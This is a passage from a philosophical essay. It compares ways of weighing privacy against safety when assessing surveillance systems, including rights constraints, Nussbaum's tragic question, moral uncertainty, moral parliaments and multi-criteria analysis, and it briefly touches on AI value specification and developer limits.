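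A pluralist can accept nearly all of this. Grace cares about numbers, since she would approve the cameras if they prevented enough assaults. But DeLong's example shows only that quantities matter, and people can compare quantities without a single exchange rate. The council's refusal reveals less than the economist suggests. If neither plan was better, the council could just as reasonably have chosen the cameras, and the $40 would then have been an upper limit on the value of anonymity instead of a lower one. Using its choice as a price in every future decision would overstate how precisely the council had valued anonymity.

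The economist's best answer is that inconsistent decisions can be wasteful. Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission argued in their reply to Kelman that avoiding calculation can cause needless deaths. Suppose one programme saves a life for every $50 million and another saves one for every $1 million. Moving $50 million from the first to the second would save 49 more lives. The argument is powerful when both programmes do the same thing. Even then, Hansson notes that people may have good reasons to pay more in some cases, such as to protect children or people who can't avoid a risk. The argument is weaker for a choice between privacy and safety, because no transfer of money is certain to produce more of both.

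The same dispute has reached AI research. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, cannot completely represent human values. Programmers can make an AI pursue several goals separately, but to act it will still need hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a person's decision each time. This is a useful warning that reporting several scores does not avoid the problem of weighing them. But Spizzirri infers too quickly that values without a common unit have no correct ranking. An arbitrary choice is also less worrying than the argument implies. If two options are on a par, Raz would say that good reasons support each and that choosing either is justified.

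### Kinds of valuing

Elizabeth Anderson objects to the single scale for a different reason. She thinks something is good if it makes sense to value it, and that people value things in different ways. In her view, comparing the overall worth of two goods is meaningful only if the comparison has a practical use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson says such a person would ordinarily think about what she owes her mother and her friend, without calculating which relationship is worth more.

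This helps explain why Ben might refuse to answer a survey asking how much money he would accept to be watched. He may regard privacy as something officials owe him, not as something he owns and might sell. An analyst who records his refusal as a price of zero or as an infinite price has misunderstood him.

Raz made a similar argument about companionship. Most people would probably be insulted if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to be a companion. Chang replies that someone who wouldn't sell a friendship might happily pay to gain one, which looks more like ranking friendship far above money than like being unable to compare them. She also points out that people sometimes have to compare goods that Anderson would rather leave uncompared. The council has to decide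 about the cameras, even if it is distasteful to ask how much privacy is worth.

Anderson's argument is therefore a stronger objection to putting a price on Ben's privacy than to ever choosing between privacy and safety. It also gives officials a reason to ask what they owe him before they ask what he would pay.

### Rights that limit the total

Someone could accept a common unit for every value and still object to adding the values up. Hansson distinguishes between comparing one person's gain with another's loss and treating the gain as compensation for the loss. Even if Ana's gain is bigger than Ben's loss, it doesn't cancel what happens to Ben. A rights constraint goes further and forbids some acts even when the total is positive. Many defenders of cost-benefit analysis accept such limits. Solow wrote that textbooks on the method already allow certain ethical or political principles to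 override its results.

Suppose police could secretly track every phone in a city of a million people for a month, without a warrant, and thereby stop some murders. Preventing a murder is worth $10 million. The average resident would pay $5 to avoid the tracking, so its ordinary privacy cost is $5 million. There are at least three ways to treat the residents' right not to be tracked:

- As a heavily weighted cost. If the analyst multiplies the ordinary cost by ten, the tracking costs $50 million.
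- As a threshold constraint. Police may not track people unless doing so would prevent a disaster, which here means at least 500 deaths.
- As an absolute constraint. Police may never do it.

| Treatment of the right | Stops 1 murder | Stops 20 murders | Stops 1,000 murders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost | Track | Track | Track |
| Cost weighted by ten | Don't track | Track | Track |
| Threshold of 500 deaths | Don't track | Don't track | Track |
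| Absolute | Don't track | Don't track | Don't track |

All three versions of the right protect residents when only one life is at stake. Weighting fits easily into an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, and some utilitarians would welcome it. Robert Nisbet, another of Kelman's critics, noted that John Stuart Mill considered some kinds of utility, above all liberty, "vastly more important" than others. But the protection that weighting gives depends on how many people share the loss. If police track only Ben, the weighted cost is $50, so recovering a $60 bicycle would justify tracking him. Most people who believe in a right against warrantless tracking would not accept that.

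A threshold avoids this result, because a bicycle is not a disaster. Chang describes moderate theories of duty as having such a threshold. On these theories, people should do their duty even when breaking it would bring somewhat better results, but not when keeping it would allow something like a global nuclear holocaust. Any exact threshold will seem arbitrary, since 499 deaths are hardly less terrible than 500. Whether a policy reaches the threshold may also depend on how officials describe it. If the tracking stops 60 murders a year, a one-year programme falls short of a threshold of 500 and a ten-year programme exceeds it. One could raise the threshold for longer programmes, but the right would then start to resemble a weighted cost again.

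The absolute version has the clearest boundary but faces the hardest objection, which is that it requires police to let 1,000 people die. A defender can reply that the murderers are responsible for those deaths, whereas police would be responsible for the tracking, but this is unlikely to satisfy the victims' families. A better argument is about trust. The prediction of 1,000 murders will probably come from the agency that wants the power to track people, and its officials have an incentive to produce a large number if they know that one would suspend the right. This argument supports a firm rule only for real agencies with uncertain forecasts, and does not show that the tracking would be wrong if everybody knew the number was correct.

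Absolute rights are also hard to apply when there is risk. A police force that carries out thousands of searches will sometimes track someone on an invalid warrant. If the right forbids any chance of this, police can never track anyone. If it allows a small chance, somebody has to decide how small, and they will probably consider what the searches achieve. A defender could narrow the right to forbid only deliberate warrantless tracking, or add an exception for emergencies. That would make the right easier to respect, but people would then do much of the weighing when they define it.

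None of these versions depends on incommensurability. A person who says that a right outranks any amount of safety has already compared the two. The city therefore cannot refute rights constraints just by finding a good way to price privacy.

### Is any option free of serious wrong?

If stopping 1,000 murders does justify the tracking, the weighted analysis gives a net benefit of $9.95 billion. Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, thinks that a choice can have a net benefit and still involve serious moral wrongdoing. In every choice, people face the "obvious question" of what to do. Sometimes they should also ask the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from such wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis can help with the obvious question, but it doesn't help answer the tragic one and often makes people overlook it.

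In the tracking case, the council might decide that allowing the murders and tracking the whole city are both seriously wrong. It could still choose the tracking as the lesser wrong, but it would then have reasons to tell residents what happened, delete the data, prevent the dilemma from recurring and perhaps pay compensation. Nussbaum thinks the main benefit of asking the question is that it encourages people to design a society in which such choices are rarer. For example, if police had no time to get a warrant, the city could pay for judges to be on call all night.

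An analyst might add a large cost for the wrong. That would improve the total, but someone who saw only a positive total still wouldn't know that the winning option wronged anyone. The assessment therefore has to report the answer to the tragic question separately.

Regret alone doesn't prove that an option is wrong or that values are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Griffin's view that people often mistake irreplaceability for incommensurability. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate might still miss the chocolate. Terrible dilemmas don't always involve different values, either. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother has to choose which of her two children a Nazi guard will kill. The options may be equally bad, but both involve the same kind of value.

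Nussbaum also has a theory of which wrongs are serious. She believes justice entitles everyone to a minimum level of certain capabilities, which are things people can do or be. These include living a life of normal length, being safe from violent assault and taking part in politics. If one policy violates such an entitlement and another does not, she sees "an extremely strong case" for ruling out the first.

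Stein (2009), in *Nussbaum*, objects from a utilitarian point of view that if society must bring everyone up to the minimum before it spends on anything else, it could owe enormous sums to people who would gain very little from them. Stein's second objection is more serious for the tracking case: Nussbaum has no principle for choosing between options that could each leave somebody below the minimum, even when one would do enormously more good. Tracking presents such a choice, because murder takes away the most basic capability and fear of being tracked may keep people out of politics. Stein adds that in practice Nussbaum falls back on something close to utilitarianism.

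This criticism weakens her theory as a complete guide to the obvious question, but barely weakens it as a guide to the tragic one, because a council can recognise that both options are wrong without knowing how to rank them. The greater difficulty for contested goods is that people may disagree about whether a wrong has occurred. For example, Ana may think that tracking her phone to stop a murder wrongs nobody, and so that the council owes her no apology.

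### Values left outside the sum

An analyst still has to decide what to put in the total and what to report beside it. Hansson describes two approaches. One is to include everything, even inequality, by putting a price on it, though he observes that people mention such analyses in defence of the method much more often than anyone carries them out. The other is to treat the analysis as covering only part of the decision and follow it with reports on the rest. Some people think the fair distribution of gains and losses belongs in those reports, because it is better to discuss justice on its own.

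The second answer seems better for a claimed right. If Ben and Ana disagree only about how much anonymity is worth, an analyst can show the total at both values. If Ben says no benefit could justify taking it away, giving it any finite value rejects his view before the council has discussed it. Leaving anonymity out would be just as unfair, so the report has to state his claim next to the total.

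*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a middle course. Assessors would first describe how an AI system affects each group's health, finances, relationships and other parts of life. They could then add these effects together, but only if nobody fell below certain floors. A big gain in entertainment, for example, could not make up for destroying a community's health. Some floors cover basic needs such as health, while others protect people's agency, including meaningful consent, freedom from manipulation and the ability to opt out. There are also floors to protect minorities from severe harm and the planet from damage that money can't repair.

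The floors capture something that a single total leaves out, and they let officials make ordinary trade-offs when nobody is in serious danger. But Ruan suggests four ways to apply them and treats the four as much the same, though they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the agency floor is 50 points, and a surveillance system would lower some residents to 45 while giving others a gain of 80.

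- A hard floor rejects the system.
- A steep penalty might count each point below the floor ten times. The loss is then 50 and the system passes by 30.
- Lexicographic priority means considering the floors before anything else. It rejects the system if another option keeps everyone at 50. If every option breaks a floor, it selects the one with the smallest breach, whereas a hard floor would reject them all.
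- A veto lets someone block the system, so the result depends on who holds the veto and whether they use it.

The penalty version lets gains offset losses below the floor, but requires a larger gain for each loss. It therefore has the same weakness as a weighted right, since a large enough benefit will always outweigh the loss.

Two floors can also conflict. Residents of a dangerous neighbourhood may need cameras to reach a basic level of security, but the same cameras leave others unable to opt out of face scanning. Ruan gives no general order of priority for such conflicts. People who disagree about a contested good will often disagree about whether it breaches a floor. Whether they think Fay's one-sided chatbot breached one, for example, will depend on whether they think it manipulated or informed her. Ruan acknowledges that no formula can set the floors and that they need democratic and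 other kinds of justification. The theory is purely conceptual so far, so nobody knows whether it would help officials make better decisions.

### Who may fix the entry?

If reasonable people will go on disagreeing about surveillance, it matters who has the authority to decide how to treat it in a ledger. Lenman (2000), in *Preferences in their Place*, points out that most liberal philosophers reject the idea that a neutral government should simply count everyone's preferences equally. They regard utilitarianism as one of the disputed views of a good life on which the state should not take sides.

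John Rawls wanted laws on basic matters of justice to rest on reasons that people with very different religions and philosophies could share. He thought they might all endorse values such as freedom and equality, each from within their own outlook. By this standard, Carl can't justify watching a minority on the grounds that its religion is false, but Ana can appeal to safety and Ben to liberty. The standard doesn't provide a way to choose between Ana's reason and Ben's.

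Gerald Gaus, a later philosopher, let people accept a law for different reasons, including religious ones. A law passed his test if every reasonable person had some reason of their own to prefer it to having no law on the subject. A single reasonable person can therefore block a law, and who benefits from this depends on what is allowed without one. If police need a law to scan faces, Ben can block the cameras. But if shops may scan faces unless a law stops them, a shopkeeper who values security can block the ban that Ben wants.

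People with different outlooks may be able to partly accept a cost-benefit analysis. Lenman reports the philosopher Donald Hubin's argument that nearly every moral view gives some weight to people's welfare, so estimates of welfare are useful even to those who reject them as the final answer. Hubin also suggested that a cost-benefit analysis might come out against using the method for certain decisions, because people might pay to live in a society that doesn't use it for them.

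Societies usually leave continuing disagreements to legislatures, and EU lawmakers have already excluded some uses of AI from any weighing of costs and benefits. Legislators answer to voters and can hear arguments that no survey would record. Kelman's critics at the Federal Trade Commission saw such accountability as a reason to state trade-offs openly. They argued that if officials decide by private reflection on rights and duties, nobody can easily tell whether they have served the public or a special interest.

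The objection is that a vote may make a decision legitimate without making it right. If most residents share Carl's dislike of a minority, the council may vote to put that minority under surveillance. Legislators may also gain from surveillance, as the mayor does. Lenman notes that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, so people must still choose a rule for deciding among the remaining views, and they may disagree about the rule too. These problems are a reason to put some protections beyond the reach of an ordinary majority, but somebody has to choose those protections as well.

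Another possibility is to give more power to the people a system affects. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes two kinds of pluralism in AI. With outcome pluralism, a system reflects a range of opinions in its answers, as when a chatbot gives three opinions about safe streets. With procedural pluralism, people can influence or challenge the categories the system uses, the evidence it relies on and the rules for combining their views. For example, residents could challenge what the designers mean by "safe". People might also be able to pause or veto a release.

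Mushkani illustrates the difference with projects on public spaces. In one, participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and inclusivity. Researchers then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority votes to train an image generator. People favoured its images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons were still neutral. Some participants may have seen a balanced trade-off that they could not express by voting for one image. In another project, 12 people rated 60 locations, and researchers applied the resulting model to about 45,000 street images. The participants had linked inclusivity to qualities such as acceptance and belonging, but the model could shift its meaning towards a street's appearance.

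These cases support the claim that consulting people early doesn't ensure that a system preserves what they meant, but they don't show that a veto would help. All three projects that Mushkani discusses come from related work by the same researcher, and Mushkani says that nobody has validated the proposed audit or shown that it improves decisions. Participating takes people's time, so the proposal includes paying them.

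It would be hard to decide who should get a veto over the bus cameras. The minority that Carl wants watched has a strong claim to one, but so do people who are afraid to wait at the stop. If both groups can veto any plan they dislike, the city keeps whatever it already has. Mushkani would limit pluralism by refusing, for example, to let a system treat the presence of marginalised people as a sign of danger. That limit is easy to defend, but it is a moral judgement that some residents will dispute. Giving people power over the process is therefore valuable because it changes who makes such judgements and how openly, but someone still has to make them.

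Developers can also set limits, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A company can act before a legislature does, and it usually knows more about what its model can do. But the people affected did not choose the company to make that decision, and a competitor may sell what the company refuses to sell.

Written limits also leave much undecided. Spizzirri notes that telling a model to be helpful and harmless describes a conflict without resolving it. The meaning of a written limit may also change over time. An assistant might ask for consent before every important action, yet build so much trust that users agree to things they would once have refused. Spizzirri concludes that developers should keep revising the values they give to AI. That is reasonable when they discover a new kind of manipulation, but a company that can easily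 revise its limits can also loosen them when they become expensive.

The objection about authority is weaker when a developer only declines to take part. A developer who refuses to build a surveillance system leaves others free to decide whether surveillance is a harm, just as a doctor who refuses to perform executions leaves the death penalty in place. If another company offers a city the same system, the city council still has to decide whether to count it as a benefit.

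## How far does the choice of method change the verdict on one system?

Suppose a city of one million people faces that decision about system A, which identifies everyone in public and keeps an archive of where they went. The city and its figures are imaginary. In millions of dollars a year, they are:

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agreed benefits, such as finding missing people | +40 |
| Agreed costs, such as equipment and staff | −30 |
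| What supporters would pay to have everyone identified | +60 |
| What opponents would need as compensation | −80 |
| What the ruling party would pay to follow its rivals | +15 |

Everyone accepts the first two entries and disputes the other three. The methods from the previous sections give these results:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 40 − 30 + 60 − 80 + 15 | +5 |
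| Deny the ruling party standing | 40 − 30 + 60 − 80 | −10 |
| Also price opponents by their willingness to pay, which is 30 | 40 − 30 + 60 − 30 | +40 |
| Leave out all contested entries | 40 − 30 | +10, with a separate statement of them |
| Break-even analysis on the agreed entries | 10 ÷ 5,000 | A 0.2% yearly chance of a $5 billion abuse cancels the +10 |
| Rights constraint | None | The city may not use A, whatever the total |

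The forecasts are the same in every row. When the city counts everything, A passes only because the ruling party would pay 15 to follow its rivals, and without that entry A would fail by 10.

The method of pricing the opponents' loss changes the total by 50, over three times as much as excluding the party does. On Zerbe's approach, the right figure depends on whether opponents have a legal right to anonymity. With the party excluded, A passes whenever the opponents' loss is valued at less than 70.

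A councillor who treats +10 as the answer is in effect valuing every contested entry at zero. The separate statement therefore has to include the supporters' 60, both figures for the opponents, and the party's 15.

The break-even figure is easier to judge over a longer period. A 0.2% chance each year adds up to about 4% over 20 years. If the council thinks a future government is more likely than that to use the archive for a $5 billion abuse, such as jailing its critics, the agreed entries no longer justify A. This comparison helps only if councillors agree on what counts as an abuse.

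### Changing the unit

Weighting gains and losses by income can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the opponents earn half the national median income and everyone else earns the median. Under the British weighting formula, each dollar the opponents lose counts about 2.5 times as much as a dollar to anyone else. Their loss rises from 30 to 74, and the total falls from +40 to −4.

*Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis* (Hammitt, 2020) shows that measuring in years of life instead of dollars can reverse a ranking. Suppose a poorer group would give up $50,000 for an extra year of life and a richer group would give up $200,000. One safety scheme gives the poorer group 30 extra years in total, and another gives the richer group 10. Each scheme costs each group $800,000, which is worth 16 years of life to the poorer group and 4 to the richer one. In dollars,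 the first scheme has a net loss of $100,000 and the second a net gain of $400,000, but in years of life the first has a net gain of 10 and the second a net loss of 10.

| Scheme | Net benefit in dollars | Net benefit in years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years for the poorer group | 1.5 million − 1.6 million = −$100,000 | 30 − 20 = +10 |
| 10 years for the richer group | 2 million − 1.6 million = +$400,000 | 10 − 20 = −10 |

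Measuring in years of life has the same effect as giving the poorer group's dollars four times the weight. Hammitt concludes that no measurement can reveal the right unit or weights, because choosing them is a value judgement. He does see one advantage in using money for an analyst who relies on the compensation test, which is that governments can transfer it from winners to losers more easily than they can transfer health.

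### Weighing ethical views by their probability

So far the assessor has chosen one rule and applied it. She might instead be unsure which ethical view is right and take two seriously. Identifying everyone is a benefit worth 60 on the security view and a harm worth 80 on the privacy view. These figures replace the three contested entries, so A scores 10 + 60 = +70 on the security view and 10 − 80 = −70 on the privacy view.

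She could follow whichever view she thinks is most likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that the result depends on how she divides up the views. If she gives the security view 55% and the privacy view 45%, she chooses A. But if she splits the security view into two versions, one about deterring crime (30%) and one about catching criminals (25%), the privacy view becomes the most likely and she rejects A, even though she still thinks there is a 55% chance that A is right.

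MacAskill and colleagues argue for maximising expected choiceworthiness instead. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a view favours an option, and credence is the probability that the assessor gives to the view. She multiplies the two for each view and adds the results:

EC(x) = p₁V₁(x) + p₂V₂(x) + …

Here p₁ is her credence in the first view and V₁(x) is the value of option x on that view. If her credence in the security view is p, the expected value of A is 70p − 70(1 − p) = 140p − 70. Doing nothing has an expected value of 0, so A is better only if p is above 50%.

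This rule treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. One might object that moral truths, unlike the weather, are not a matter of chance. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th digit of π is a 7. The digit is already fixed, but someone who has not worked it out can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

They also imagine a woman who is unsure whether chickens are persons and doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which it is before deciding whether to eat chicken. Similarly, an assessor may feel uneasy about A without knowing whether she fears what police will do with the archive or thinks that identifying everyone is wrong in itself.

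The rule becomes more useful when the city has a third option. System B searches for someone only when police have a warrant, and it deletes its archive. Its agreed net benefit is +6. The security view adds 25 for the contested use and the privacy view subtracts 4, so B scores +31 on the security view and +2 on the privacy view.

| Option | Security view | Privacy view | Expected value if p = 40% | If p = 60% | If p = 70% |
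|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | +70 | −70 | −14 | +14 | +28 |
| B | +31 | +2 | +13.6 | +19.4 | +22.3 |

The expected value of B is 31p + 2(1 − p) = 29p + 2. The expected value of A, 140p − 70, is higher only if p is above about 65%. At 60%, the assessor thinks A is probably the best option but still chooses B, because choosing A over B loses 72 if the privacy view is right, while choosing B over A loses only 39 if the security view is right.

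Many people would hedge by choosing an option that isn't best on any view they find plausible. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. She is 50% confident that chimpanzees' welfare matters greatly. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong whether or not their welfare matters greatly, but giving it all to either one risks a grave wrong. A rule requiring her always to do what is best on some view she finds plausible would forbid splitting the drug, which is the most sensible choice.

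### Objections to the expected value

The calculation assumes that one point on the security view matters as much as one point on the privacy view. Putting both in dollars makes them look easier to compare than they are. If the privacy view's points matter twice as much, A is better than doing nothing only above 67% credence in the security view, and better than B only above 79%. The assessor can't use a survey to decide whether to double the privacy view's points, because the two views disagree about what is at stake.

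When views have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues rescale their scores to have the same variance, a measure of spread. This gives the views equal influence, but it makes the comparison between two options depend on what else is on the list. If the list contains only A and doing nothing, A wins when the assessor's credence in the view that favours it is above 50%. Adding B changes the spread of both views' scores and lowers that threshold to 46%. An assessor with a credence of 48% would therefore switch from preferring doing nothing to preferring A only because someone proposed B.

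She would choose B in any case, but the change is still odd. Newberry and Ord note in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) that rescaling can break the principle that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a comparison. Rescaling over every option the city might ever face would avoid this, but nobody could list them all.

Another objection is that an extreme view can determine the result even when the assessor thinks it is unlikely to be right. Suppose she gives 1% credence to the view that identifying everyone is infinitely wrong. The expected value of A is then minus infinity, even if she is 99% sure that A is a good idea. If she also gives some credence to the view that leaving people unprotected is infinitely wrong, doing nothing has an expected value of minus infinity too, and the rule can't rank the two options. Large finite scores can have a similar effect. If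 she gives 95% credence to the security view, which scores A at 70, and 5% to a view that scores it at −2,000, the expected value of A is still negative (0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −33.5).

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, as when someone thinks there is a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven. They expect any solution for facts to work for ethics too, though they admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory one yet. This is a fair defence of the analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't give the city a number. They also suggest that an absolute view may only rank options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. The assessor could then combine the rankings with a voting rule, and the absolute view could no longer overwhelm the others.

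Views on which some options can't be compared can also distort the verdict. Suppose the assessor gives 0.01% credence to the view that one person's gain can't be compared with another's loss. If she assigns numbers to the missing comparisons, she could choose ones large enough to reverse any verdict. MacAskill and colleagues would again rescale the scores, which keeps those numbers from growing without limit. In their example, saving 100 lives then ranks above preventing someone else's headache.

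For a city, the biggest difficulty may be deciding whose credence to use. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* distinguishes a person's uncertainty about morality from moral disagreement between people. Expected choiceworthiness was designed for the first problem. An official who is 70% confident in the security view has a reason to vote for A, but her confidence gives Ben no reason to accept that choice. She could instead use the share of residents who hold each view, but that would treat a view's popularity as the probability that it is right.

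### Bargaining in a moral parliament

The moral parliament tries to avoid putting views on a common scale. Bostrom (2009) described it as "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it was under-determined. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the assessor works through these steps:

1. She imagines 100 delegates and divides them among the views according to her credences. If her credence in the security view is 60%, it gets 60 delegates.
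2. The delegates bargain. They can trade votes on one issue for votes on another or propose new options.
3. They vote, believing that the winner will be drawn by lot and that each option's chance equals its share of the votes. This gives even a small group something to bargain with.
4. The option with the most votes actually wins, so the assessor doesn't have to act on an unlucky draw. Real politicians would soon notice the trick, but she can stipulate that imaginary ones don't.

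A view on which the stakes are infinite gets no extra delegates in the parliament, so it can't dominate the decision as easily. The parliament may also be better at finding compromises. Suppose one option scores 100 on the first view and 0 on the second, another has the reverse scores, and a compromise scores 45 on both. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness never selects the compromise, because one of the extreme options always has an expected value of at least 50. Delegates might well agree on it, since it spares both sides the risk of getting nothing.

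The delegates might not choose system B, even though it looks like a compromise of this kind. Suppose there are 60 security delegates and 40 privacy delegates. If everyone votes for their favourite, the security delegates expect a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, which is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 31 = 54.4 to them. Agreeing on B would give them only 31. Unless the privacy delegates offer them votes on something else, they will refuse and A will win. At the same credence, expected choiceworthiness selects B.

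Different bargaining rules give a different answer. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* replaces the voting with a version of the Nash solution from economics. The simplest form selects the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the city does nothing when the delegates fail to agree, the privacy delegates block A because they would lose 70, and B wins with a product of 31 × 2 = 62. The paper leaves open whether bargaining is better than expected choiceworthiness with rescaled scores.

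Majority votes in the parliament can also be inconsistent. Suppose the delegates are split equally among three views. The first group ranks three options X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. The assessor can use the votes to choose between any two options, but not to rank all three consistently.

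Newberry and Ord add that a parliament that takes decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that is worse on every view than another available series. Taking every decision at once would avoid this, but then nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. They concede that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government. This is a serious weakness for a city assessing one camera system, because an official could choose the parliamentary rules that produce the result she wants.

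### Requiring every view to agree

A unanimity rule avoids both credences and bargaining. It ranks one option above another only if no view considers it worse and at least one considers it better:

x is better than y if Vᵢ(x) ≥ Vᵢ(y) for every view i, and Vᵢ(x) > Vᵢ(y) for at least one.

The result is what economists call a partial ordering, because it may leave some pairs unranked. For the city it gives:

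| Comparison | Security view | Privacy view | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or nothing | A, by 70 | Nothing, by 70 | None |
| B or nothing | B, by 31 | B, by 2 | B is better |
| A or B | A, by 39 | B, by 72 | None |

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, defends choosing from such an incomplete ranking. He calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Before anybody proposes B, both A and doing nothing are maximal. Afterwards, A and B are maximal and doing nothing is not, so the city has a reason to act even though no option is optimal.

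Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better, though either would have been better than starving. He also points out that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could agree on abolishing slavery although they would probably have disagreed about the ideal society to replace it. Similarly, people who will never agree about mass identification can agree that searches with a warrant are better than none.

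The rule uses each view only to rank the options, so nobody has to decide how many security points equal one privacy point. Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, warns that analysts who insist on a complete ranking tend to ignore important values that are hard to measure or less widely agreed on. He would let them use a range of weights instead and report only the rankings that hold across the whole range. Narrowing the range can settle more comparisons. If debate persuaded defenders of the privacy view that the harm from A was only 9, A would score +1 on that view and would be better than nothing on both views.

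The main objection is that the rule gives no answer in the hardest cases. The council asked whether to buy A, and the rule neither recommends A nor rules it out. Like a veto, the lack of an answer helps whoever likes the present arrangement.

A unanimous verdict can also be fragile. B beats choosing nothing by only 2 on the privacy view. If that view subtracted 7 for the contested use instead of 4, B would score −1 and the unanimity rule would give no verdict on any of the three pairs. Adding another view could also remove the verdict, however few people hold it. An assessor must therefore decide which views are reasonable enough to include, which gives her much of the power she would have had by choosing the weights.

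### Scoring several criteria

Multi-criteria analysis is a more familiar way for officials to compare unlike values. According to *MCDA for Complex Public Decisions*, the analyst defines the options, chooses criteria, scores each option on each criterion and weights the criteria. In the simplest version she then adds up the weighted scores:

S(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + …

The formula in multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) resembles the one for expected choiceworthiness, but its weights measure how important each criterion is, not how likely an ethical view is to be right. The UK government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* describes the method as especially effective when criteria are hard to compare directly and several groups' perspectives may matter. However, *MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* reports that the British government was cautious about using it for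 the final step, which involves money.

Suppose system A scores 100 out of 100 for safety and 0 for privacy, while system B scores 40 and 90. With equal weights, A gets 50 and B gets 65. An analyst then splits safety into "less crime" and "people feel safer", gives each system its old safety score on both, and weights all three criteria equally. A now gets 67 and B gets 57, so the ranking has reversed even though she has learned nothing new about either system.

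She could avoid this by dividing the old safety weight between the two new criteria. Disagreement about what counts as a good score is harder to handle. A criterion called "privacy" gives higher scores for more anonymity, but someone who thinks a safe city is one where everyone is identifiable would reverse them. The analyst can run the method once for each view and publish both results, but to combine them she would need another way to settle the disagreement.

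### Options, double counting and incentives

The assessor can influence the result through her choice of which options to compare, before she sets any weights. If her credence in the security view is 60% and the report compares A only with doing nothing, A wins by 14. Once the report includes B, A loses to B by 5.4. A police force that wants A therefore has a reason to leave B out. Opponents of A may also prefer to leave B out if they think the council would reject surveillance altogether when A is the only form on offer.

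Surveys may fail to distinguish the options. Sen describes an experiment in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Opponents of surveillance might likewise demand the same compensation, 80, for B as for A because they are reacting to surveillance in general. If the assessor entered 80 for B under the privacy view, B would score 6 − 80 = −74, and the views would no longer agree in its favour. She should ask about the archive and the warrants separately before treating 80 as the harm from B.

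Double counting can also change the verdict. The agreed benefits of 40 may already include the value of preventing assaults, and some of the supporters' 60 may be what they would pay to prevent the same assaults. If the overlap is 20, removing it changes the result of counting everything from +5 to −15. The opponents' 80 may also include their fear that a future government will abuse the archive. An assessor who subtracts another 10 for a 0.2% chance of abuse causing $5 billion in harm may be counting that fear twice. But if opponents have underestimated the danger, or if most of the victims would be people nobody surveyed, omitting this separate deduction would miss part of the loss.

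The assessor also risks double counting when she uses ethical views. The privacy view's 80 happens to equal the compensation that opponents would demand. If she subtracts both figures, she counts the opponents' objection once as a preference and again as a moral judgement. She could have a reason to do this if she thinks that identifying people wrongs them as well as upsetting them, but then she needs to say so and estimate the wrong separately.

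Honest assessors will sometimes disagree about all these choices, so a biased assessor can easily pass for an honest one. Someone who wants A can value the opponents' loss by their willingness to pay and leave out B. Someone who wants to stop A can use the compensation figure, deny the party standing and give 5% weight to a view that scores A at −2,000. Each choice can be reasonably defended, so an outsider can't detect the bias by checking the choices one at a time.

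Sen recommends treating weights as tentative and revising them once their results are known, because people may not understand what their values imply until they see them applied. This is good advice for a council still working out what it thinks, but it also gives an official an excuse to keep adjusting the weights until she gets the verdict her employer wants.

A city could limit the problem by fixing the options and methods before collecting the figures and recording the reason for every later change. It could also let opponents add an option to the list. This would have brought B to the council's attention, though the city would still have to decide who counts as an opponent. An independent assessor would also help, but only if the ruling party does not choose her.

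### What should the report disclose?

The council will see only what the assessor reports. For system A, a useful report would contain at least:

- Every option she considered, including B, with who proposed it and why she rejected any others.
- The agreed subtotal of +10, before any contested entry.
- Each contested entry on a separate line, with its sign on each view, the people whose gains or losses it counts, and whether it measures willingness to pay or willingness to accept.
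- The points at which the verdict changes, such as a credence of 50% for A against nothing and 65% for A against B.
- Any claim that a right forbids the system, stated beside the total and not converted into dollars.
- Any important effect that she could not value.

Sen has no solution for projects that change people's values, but says that an analyst who ignores the problem should say so, even if she has the "excellent reason" that nobody knows what to do about it. If system A gradually made residents stop minding being watched, the assessor should report this even if she could not decide whether it was a benefit.

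A list of this kind would also suit a company's report on an AI model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. They add that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use new models internally than about public releases. A company might use a persuasive model for its own lobbying before selling it, so a report written only at release would come too late.

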